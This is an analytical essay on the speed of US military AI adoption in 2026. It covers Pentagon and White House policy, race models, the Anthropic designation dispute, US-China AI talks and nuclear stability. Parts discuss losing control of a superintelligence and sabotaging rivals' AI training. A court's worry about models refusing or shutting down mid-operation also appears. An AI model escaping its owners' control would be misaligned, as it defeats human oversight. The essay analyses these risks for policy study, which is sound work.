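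A state that has secretly broken an enemy's encryption cannot freely act on what it learns. During the Second World War, the Allies read German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine. Before attacking a supply convoy they had learned about from these messages, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over it so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found it. Britain kept the codebreaking secret until the 1970s.

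The American government gave up much of the intelligence it might have gained from these discoveries when it urged everyone to change their encryption, since China can follow the same advice. It may have judged that the risk to American companies and agencies outweighed the potential benefit to the NSA. It may also have doubted that the weaknesses would stay secret, because two companies had independently found weaknesses. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

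The United States has probably kept part of the advantage. Any Chinese messages that the NSA has already recorded will remain vulnerable, however quickly Beijing changes its systems. If a working attack needs as much computing power as VandeHei's account suggests, American organisations are also better placed to carry it out. But Chinese researchers now know there are weaknesses to find.

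## The Pentagon's decision in 2026 not to wait

The CIA's old purchasing process would have used up the entire lead that Mythos offered. Three months before the model appeared, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to stop such delays. His memorandum of 9 January 2026, which the Department of War (2026) adopted as its AI strategy, contains the strongest official case against waiting.

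### The January strategy

Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to make this a main criterion when buying models.

He headed this order "AI Model Parity", meaning that the armed forces should have models as new as the ones those companies sell to the public, instead of ones that are "months or years old". This differs from parity between states, because the Pentagon could achieve it while far ahead of China or behind it.

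Much of the strategy concerns delays inside the department. An official who refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI office has seven days to justify the refusal. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible barriers. Within 180 days, new AI contracts had to permit "any lawful use".

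Seven projects were to set the pace. One, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Another is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". Every other part of the department had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own that would "fast-follow" these seven. So Hegseth wanted the United States to move first and most of its armed forces to copy whatever worked.

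Hegseth's most contentious claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its designers and users intend. Hegseth published no estimate of either risk, and his claim covers everything from drafting letters to choosing targets.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* defends the focus on speed. It argues that the Pentagon has usually failed at adopting technology rather than inventing it, and that China's system is good at moving civilian technology into military use. On this view, the United States can't copy China's political control over companies, so it has to learn faster and replace its systems more quickly.

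### What NSPM-11 changed

President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, NSM-25, and aimed to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". Agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly bring in models from several companies.

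The rules for suppliers became much stricter. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, as far as the law permits, though agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

Trump also required AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and ordered common testing methods and a test range. This partly corrects the January strategy, in which Hegseth had accepted imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. But the memorandum has no rule for cases where proper testing takes longer than 30 days.

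Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations see less of a break. Michael Horowitz, who developed adoption-capacity theory, finds "more continuity than change" because both administrations held human commanders responsible for how they use AI. He is less sure that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

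### How fielding time can reverse a lead

Fielding time is the time between a technology becoming available and a military or intelligence service using it regularly. Suppose one state gets a new kind of model six months before its rival but needs 12 months to field it, while the rival needs four. The rival will field its own version 10 months after the first state got the model, two months before the first state does.

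In general, the leader fields first only if its fielding time is shorter than its lead in models plus the rival's fielding time. The table keeps the rival's figures constant and varies the leader's. The last column assumes that both sides keep updating their models and that capability doubles every six months.

| Leader's fielding time | Leader fields in month | Rival fields in month | Capability of leader's fielded models relative to rival's |
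|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 | 10 | 0.8 times |
| 10 months | 10 | 10 | 1 times |
| 6 months | 6 | 10 | 1.6 times |
| 1 month | 1 | 10 | 2.8 times |

Cutting fielding time from 12 months to one saves 11 months, almost twice the original lead in models. This is the best argument for Hegseth's target. A government can probably shorten its own procedures more easily than it can make its companies invent things faster.

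But even when a model reaches a military network within 30 days, units still have to supply data, change their procedures and learn when to distrust its answers before they can use it regularly. If that takes another eight months, the leader in this example fields the model in month 9, only a month before its rival. Later models may be quicker to adopt, because Hegseth also ordered modular systems in which one component can be replaced without rebuilding the whole system.

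### Testing the argument for speed

Hegseth's case depends on four premises: the United States can use its lead before losing it, experience with AI accumulates, armed forces adopt technology slowly, and rivals will not wait.

The premise that a state can use a short lead is convincing for breaking into foreign networks but much less so for winning a war, as the campaign against Iran showed.

Not all the experience a military accumulates will be useful. Hegseth counts "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of operations among the advantages that no other military can replicate. Much of that data comes from wars against insurgents, who had no satellites, warships or powerful jammers, so it may be a poor guide to a war with China. Habits probably carry over better, because a unit that has learned to check its software's suggestions keeps that skill when the model changes. A military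 can also learn the wrong lesson from experience, as the British navy did with aircraft carriers.

There is strong evidence that armed forces adopt technology slowly, such as the year-long approvals of new software. But slow adoption is a better reason to start early than to set a 30-day deadline for every model. If a unit needs a year to learn a system, it loses little by getting the latest version in month 3 instead of month 1.

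The PLA's short deadlines for suppliers show that China is not waiting to adopt military AI. It is less clear how much of this haste is a response to the United States, but the PLA seems to follow American programmes closely, and Hegseth's strategy is public. American policy can therefore speed up or slow down a rival to some extent.

### The case for waiting

New models are unreliable in ways that take time to discover. A military that waited six months after a model's release could learn from the mistakes of millions of civilian users. Under a 30-day rule, the armed forces would discover many of the faults themselves.

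Hurrying also makes the government more dependent on a few suppliers. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, says that American national security "runs on AI infrastructure it does not own". The Foreign Policy Research Institute warns that the 30-day target could deepen this dependence, because only a few companies make frontier models. Buying from several of them, as NSPM-11 requires, helps if one company withdraws or fails, but it helps less if their models share weaknesses.

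Security may suffer too. The institute points out that forcing units to share data lets a spy steal more in a single break-in. If security engineers cannot keep up, the damage from an intrusion will spread more widely through the armed forces.

Finally, a follower can copy a leader cheaply, as Britain did with ironclads and DeepSeek did with reasoning models. This argument is weaker for the United States because no other country is ahead of it in frontier models. But the United States could still let others discover the best military uses of AI, and Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones show how much it might learn by doing so.

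### The break-even between failing and falling behind

A state deciding whether to field a system now or test it for longer can compare two expected losses. Let *p* be the extra chance of a serious failure if the state fields the system now, and *F* the loss from that failure. Let *q* be the extra chance that a rival gains a usable advantage during the delay, and *B* the loss from that advantage. Fielding the system now is better only if *pF* is less than *qB*.

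Suppose *p* is 10%, *F* is 50, *q* is 20% and *B* is 30, with both losses in arbitrary units. The expected loss from failure is 5 and the expected loss from falling behind is 6, so the state should move early.

Suppose that the rival hurries, which doubles *q* to 40%. The expected loss from falling behind rises to 12, and the case for speed looks much stronger. But if the state skips tests to keep up, and *p* rises to 30%, its expected loss from failure becomes 15, and it would do better to wait. And if half of the rival's rushed systems don't work, *q* falls back to 20%.

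The answer also varies between uses. If logistics software sends ammunition to the wrong depot, *F* is small and a quick trial makes sense. If warning software falsely reports a nuclear attack, *F* is enormous, and the risk could outweigh any benefit from speed even when *p* is tiny. Hegseth's general claim that slowness is the greater risk may be right for most of the department's work but badly wrong for some of it.

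Testing is only part of the time it takes to field a system. A system doesn't become safer by sitting for four months while officials argue over a contract, so removing that delay reduces the loss from falling behind without raising the chance of failure. Much of the January strategy is meant to remove such delays. Its order to share data might even prevent some accidents like the strike on the school at Minab.

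The board that removes pointless delays can also waive useful tests. The Foreign Policy Research Institute suggests following every waiver with continuous evaluation and measuring how quickly a unit can restore the previous version when an update fails. If units can do this quickly, the armed forces could move early at a lower *F*, at least where the first failure is not catastrophic.

### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

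If each side hurries because the other does, both may take risks that neither wanted. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

In the model, each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

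Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. If there are *n* teams and none knows its own or any other team's capability, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. The following figures are for two teams and come from this formula and their formulas for better-informed teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Disaster if no capability is known | Disaster if each team knows its own | Disaster if both teams know both |
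|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The danger falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting safety. Adding teams usually increases the danger. With *e* = 1, μ = 2 and no information, the chance of disaster is zero for two teams and 60% for five.

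Surprisingly, more information can make the race more dangerous. A team that can see its rival is close knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. When both capabilities are known, the stronger team wins, but it can maintain a safety level of only its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. At full enmity, a lead of 0.9 means a 10% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.3 means 70%. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when that capability is low, but a weak team seldom wins. However, when enmity and μ are both low, as in the fourth row, it is safer for both teams to know everything than for each to know only its own capability.

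This result matters for NSPM-11, which directs intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI. If the race is close and hostile, learning exactly how close it is could tempt a government to drop precautions.

But the model's uninformed teams know the range of possible capabilities and choose sensibly on that basis, whereas Horowitz expects governments that cannot see a rival's progress to assume the worst. Such a government might take more risks than a well-informed one. The model also leaves out agreements, which usually require each side to know what the other is doing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

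The model best fits a race for AI so powerful that one failure would ruin everybody. It fits the Pentagon's everyday software less well, because a bad targeting system harms particular people and its owner can usually switch it off.

### The arguments against racing to superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all mental work. The case for racing to build it starts from the belief that the first state to control it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for that state to impose its will on all rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds other arguments for racing before rejecting it. Safety researchers may need advanced models to study and to help with their work, and the benefits to medicine and the economy would arrive sooner.

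Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use some of its time advantage to work on safety. The race model partly supports his argument, since a leader that is far ahead can take more precautions without falling behind. But a state that races to get such a lead may end up with a narrow one.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the racers' assumptions but argue that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give one state power over all the others, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its owner if the owner lost control of it. And the few people in charge of it could overpower Congress and the courts, which might end the democracy the project was meant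 to protect.

The danger of war is the most disputed part of this argument. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose racing, but doubt that a government would attack a nuclear power over something leaders may regard as science fiction. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. If he is right, there is less reason to fear an attack, but also less to gain from winning the race.

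In Katzke and Futerman's example of why a government might still go ahead, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build it. If they don't, they see a 20% chance that China will build one, which they consider as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would build it. This is the break-even test with equal losses on both sides, and an agreement that brought the 20% below 10% would reverse the result.

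They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, *p* would have to be above 50%. Imperfect inspections can still work, but how imperfect they can be depends on how bad both governments believe a race would be.

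Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a less hopeful game, in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then cut the value of both racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race. Racing is still the best choice, since it brings 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. To make restraint rational, they need to show that racing alone is worth less than 3.

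Opponents of racing have some good arguments. Superintelligence may arrive through many small steps, none of which gives control over a rival that is only one step behind. A rival could steal the model, because most AI companies' security is at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and only level 5 would stop a determined major power. Racing would also leave less time for safety research. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Better models might do that research faster, but a government in a race would be tempted to use them to increase capability instead.

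It also matters whether China is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues argue that it does not appear to be, at least in public, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Public behaviour is only limited evidence of what a government is doing in secret. Katzke and Futerman argue that the huge data centres required would be hard to hide, though they concede that more efficient training could change this. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware eventually, so restraint might only delay it, though safety researchers could use the extra time.

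None of this is a reason for the Pentagon to delay adopting models that companies have already released. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a state can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. The two are connected mainly because they can look alike from abroad. When the Department of War writes of an "AI arms race" and military "dominance", Chinese leaders may find it hard to tell which of the two the United States is pursuing.

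### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted terms allowing all lawful uses, as Hegseth's strategy required. After months of negotiations failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026.

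The courts have split over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the measure unlawful retaliation. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

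A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business and that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

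The Pentagon fears that a model will refuse to act in war, while Anthropic fears that it will act wrongly. A written ban on two uses is easier to plan around than an unexpected shutdown, which weakens the court's example. But commanders can't always predict what they will need, and a supplier that bans two uses today might ban more later.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

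The case may still not decide who should set the limits on military AI. In Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment of NSPM-11, Nguyen lists the company, the executive, the courts and Congress as candidates, and favours Congress. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. The dispute is at odds with Hegseth's wish to give his forces the latest models, since Anthropic makes some of the best.

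### Results so far

The NSA's integration of Mythos is the fastest on public record, taking less than half of Hegseth's 30 days. But the NSA's use was experimental, and few military units could expect as much help from a company's engineers as the NSA received.

Progress elsewhere has taken months. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists agreements made in May with eight AI companies to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. The agreements came about four months after the January strategy, and signing an agreement is only an early step in fielding a model. The department announced Agent Network, one of the seven projects, in June, within the six months Hegseth had allowed for first demonstrations.

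Many more people now have access to AI. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes GenAI.mil, a platform the department launched in December 2025 for its three million personnel. Maven has also spread quickly. Wider access doesn't show whether anyone is making better decisions. The war with Iran is also weak evidence. It began only 50 days after Hegseth signed his strategy, so American forces fought its first weeks mostly with systems and habits they already had.

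## The American-Chinese talks on AI and whether parity would be stable

President Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, three times in 2026, and their governments agreed to start discussing the dangers of AI. The Pentagon was hurrying to field AI at the same time. Both countries have second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that could survive a first attack and be used to retaliate. Parity would be much safer if neither country could find the other's second-strike weapons than if both could.

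### What the governments put in writing

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026), from China's state news agency. More detailed commitments followed Xi's visit to Washington in September. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that a White House fact sheet includes the same two items. The White House added that both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list still calls it AI.

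The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This is the most striking claim about the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, and only the American side has made it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describes human control of AI as something Xi called for, and does not mention military uses.

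| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Written, next session "by November" | Written, next session "in November" |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written | Written |
| Humans in military AI decisions | Bessent, in a television interview | Absent from Xinhua's report |
| Dialogue on nuclear risks, with Russia | Joint statement | Joint statement |

Bessent may well be right, since leaders often agree on things that their officials never write down. But his wording was loose. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes a sentence in which he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and the second phrase would leave out a great many drone strikes. An older, narrower commitment is better documented. In November 2024, both governments recorded that Xi and President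 Biden wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel and what information each side would have to give. A Soviet-American agreement of 1971 was more specific, requiring each side to notify the other at once of an unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A channel also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

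Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February. The leaders proposed no new limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable.

Beijing and Washington may want different things from such talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw an earlier AI dialogue mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans treated it as a specialised channel for managing risks. If that is still true, China may suspend the AI talks over an unrelated dispute. It suspended nuclear talks after a single meeting in November 2023 because the United States was sending arms to Taiwan, according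 to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful in September, telling the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level and military contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

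### Whether AI could expose hidden nuclear weapons

China has more than 600 nuclear warheads and the United States more than 5,000, so China has more reason to fear a disarming strike. Because an enemy knows where missile silos are, China's ability to retaliate depends heavily on submarines and on missiles moved by truck.

Navies find submarines mostly by sound. AI could detect faint engine sounds in ocean noise, combine recordings from many microphones and predict where a submarine is going. Underwater drones might follow it from port. Chinese submarines are more exposed than American ones because they have to pass between islands to reach the open Pacific. In 2009, American naval intelligence rated China's main missile submarine as noisier than Soviet ones of the 1970s, though newer boats are probably quieter.

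Submarines are hard to find at sea because water absorbs light and most radio waves within a short distance, and a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance. If a magnetic sensor could detect a submarine one kilometre away, covering ten million square kilometres of ocean would take about 3.2 million sensors. Software that could detect a signal ten times weaker would extend the range only to about 2.2 kilometres, and the search would still need nearly 700,000 sensors. Searching a strait is much easier, but China can avoid the straits by keeping its submarines close to home, where its own ships and aircraft can chase off pursuers. Its newer missiles can reach part of the United States from there.

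Missile trucks are easier to see. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate weapons and better sensors were making nuclear forces much harder to protect. AI strengthens their case, since it can compare thousands of radar images and detect which truck has moved. But the attacker must still hit the truck. If a launcher moves once an hour on average and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher would be gone 39% of the time, even if the attacker fired the instant he saw it. Tunnels and decoys would lower his chances further.

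A disarming strike must also be almost perfect. The following figures assume 100 launchers and an equal, independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

In a strike against nuclear missiles, a success rate that would be excellent in a conventional war still leaves enough of them to destroy several cities. Missile defences might stop a few of the surviving missiles, which is one reason China objects to American defences.

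The table's weak assumption is that launchers fail independently of one another. If hackers could stop launch orders from reaching the crews, every launcher might fail at once. A model that finds software flaws as well as Claude Mythos makes this easier to imagine. But nuclear powers keep their command networks apart from the internet and have other ways of sending orders. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real system without risking discovery. Libicki warns that attackers often can't tell whether a cyberattack has worked, and that problem is especially serious here, because a president who relied on the attack would risk losing several cities if the untried code failed.

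On this evidence, neither country is likely to be able to disarm the other soon. The United States might destroy most of China's nuclear force in a surprise attack, but China could retaliate with the rest.

### Why a false belief could start a war

Governments act on what they believe about a rival's abilities. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND concluded in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that perceptions of AI may matter as much as what it can really do.

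Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *q* that its enemy is about to attack. It would lose *A* if the enemy struck first, and *B* if it struck first itself, because the enemy would retaliate. Striking first looks better if *q* is greater than *B*/*A*. When both sides' forces can survive an attack, it makes little difference who strikes first. If *B* is 95 and *A* is 100, the government would have to be more than 95% sure that an attack was coming. Now suppose it comes to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the enemy has used AI to find all of the government's missiles, so that it would be unable to retaliate or bargain after an attack. If *A* rises to 190, the threshold falls to 50%.

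The economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960 how such fears reinforce each other. If China is more likely to shoot early, the United States has more reason to do so too, which confirms China's fear. A Chinese first strike would still be close to suicide, because the United States has 5,000 warheads. Rather than strike first, a frightened government is more likely to scatter its missiles, let junior officers launch them, or prepare to fire as soon as its radars indicate an attack. Each of these steps makes an accident more likely. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is working on the last one.

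A search for conventional missiles can look like preparation for a strike on nuclear ones. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, so American forces looking for DF-26s to protect their aircraft carriers would also find some of China's nuclear weapons. Chinese officers could not know whether the Americans were after the conventional missiles or the nuclear ones.

### Soviet-American parity and the agreements of 1972

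According to the argument that parity steadies relations, a government that can't disarm its rival has little to gain from attacking or from a costly attempt to get ahead. It can also accept limits if its rival does too.

The United States and the Soviet Union had reached roughly this position by May 1972, when they signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two small sites for shooting down missiles, later cut to one. Both governments agreed to stay vulnerable because a country with a good defence might be tempted to strike first, knowing it would have to stop only the few enemy missiles that survived. The other agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet ones on land. The United States accepted the lower figure because it had more bombers and was fitting several warheads to each missile.

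That freedom to add warheads became the agreement's weakness. Both sides added them. Although the number of launchers stayed level, by the late 1970s many American planners feared that Soviet missiles, each carrying up to ten warheads, could destroy the American silos in a single strike. The treaty on defences was more durable and lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The United States and the Soviet Union were never at parity in information. Austin Long and Brendan Green showed in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American intelligence became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines. The Soviets learned of this partly from John Walker, their spy in the American navy, and responded by building quieter submarines and keeping many of them near home. The United States therefore had an advantage over part of the Soviet second-strike force for years without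 this causing a war. But the Soviet Union also had more than a thousand missiles on land, and China could lose far fewer weapons and still be able to retaliate.

### Why parity might be dangerous

A country that is level with its rival in AI today may be behind next year. A new missile force takes years to build, and the rival can watch it happen, but a better AI model can reach every command post as fast as an update can be installed. A government that expects to fall behind has a reason to act while it is still level. Parity also looks unstable in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where both sides have the strongest reason to cut safety when the race is close.

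Fast systems on both sides also leave less time to think. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them the alarm was false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket engines.

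Automated systems can also react to each other. In May 2010 trading programs helped drive American share prices down by about 9%. Prices then largely recovered, and the whole episode lasted little more than half an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading when this happens, but no similar body can halt the military equivalent, which Scharre has called a "flash war".

Speed is a real danger when aircraft, ships and air defences meet in a crisis. The argument is less convincing for nuclear retaliation, because a submarine that nobody can find can wait for days. Petrov's superiors were in a hurry mainly because they thought an attack could destroy their missiles and command posts. Two countries at parity can therefore take their time only if each can hide its forces from the other.

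### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest a form of stability that does not need an agreement, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that saw a rival about to build overwhelmingly powerful AI would sabotage the project, and because every state knows this, none would try. The saboteur might use spies to quietly spoil a training run, hack the power supply or, if all else failed, bomb the data centre. To keep such a conflict small, they recommend that states explain in advance what they would respond to and build data centres away from cities.

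A government would struggle to know when to act. Unlike a missile test, a new training method is not visible, and a data centre that is training a dangerous model may look just like one that is answering customers' questions. The government might act too late if it waited for proof, or attack an ordinary company if it acted on suspicion. Nuclear deterrence is easier because states threaten to respond to an attack that everyone can see.

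Sabotage may also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within about a year. A developer can likewise restore a spoiled training run from a saved copy. A secret attack also may not deter anyone, since the victim may blame a bug.

An open attack would send a clear message, but it could start a war. The data centre might also be running hospitals' records or the armed forces' logistics, and the victim could not be sure that the first strike would be the last. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, but that attack killed nobody. Bombing a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia could kill people, and the United States and China, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons.

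The proposal works best against a huge, years-long project that rivals can watch. It would probably have little effect on a country making steady progress in many ordinary data centres. It would also make parity awkward, because each side would have to let the other see its most valuable computers and leave them exposed to attack.

### Whether China would agree, and keep its word

Supporters of negotiation can argue that China is more willing to talk because it thinks it is behind. Xi has repeatedly called for cooperation on AI safety, including in Shenzhen. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) contrasts his position there with Trump's. Chinese scholars also admit in print that their country trails in military AI.

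With nuclear weapons, however, being behind has had the opposite effect. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less motivation to accept limits because its arsenal is so much smaller. Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building warheads, they asked whether he would give up 2,000. The two attitudes are consistent, because the appeal of a limit depends on who would have to stop first. A freeze at present levels would keep China behind, while an equal ceiling would bind the United States first and let China catch up. In AI, China would probably favour ceilings, and the United States would favour freezes.

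There are small signs of movement on nuclear arms control. The Arms Control Association observes that Xi's statement in Shenzhen left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. He may have dropped the condition, or he may have just been polite to his guests. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, wrote in September that Beijing "has not let its guard down" despite Trump's friendly gestures (Hass (2026), in *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump*).

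Opponents of an agreement fear that China would cheat while American companies, watched by journalists and courts, kept to the rules. The United States would then have given up its lead for nothing. Bessent calls that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Each side has also suspected that calls for restraint were a trick. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "fearmongering" to help America.

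Soviet cheating is the best precedent for these fears, and it shows how much a treaty depends on what the other side can see. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. The ban had no inspections, and weapons laboratories look like civilian ones from above. The Soviets also built a giant radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty on missile defences. American satellites spotted it in 1983, years before it could have worked, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and tore it down.

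### What inspectors could check

AI software is much more like the laboratories than the radar. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a drive small enough for a spy to pocket. Nobody can count such files the way satellites counted missile silos, so an agreement to keep the two countries' models equally good would be almost impossible to verify.

Hardware would be easier to inspect. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, give off heat that satellites can detect, and need chips that only a few factories can make. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips and check whether the records matched the training the owner had declared. If a fraction *f* of the chips had been used for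 forbidden training, a sample of *n* would include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For *f* = 1%, a sample of 300 chips gives a 95% chance, however many chips the data centre has.

That only works for chips the inspectors know about, so a small secret data centre with smuggled chips would escape. A limit on computing power would also get weaker every year. If the computing power needed for a given performance falls by a factor of three a year, as Dotterrer writes, a limit that blocks a certain model today would permit one with the same performance next year, because it would need only a third of the hardware. After three years it would need a twenty-seventh. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and both sides' companies would object each time.

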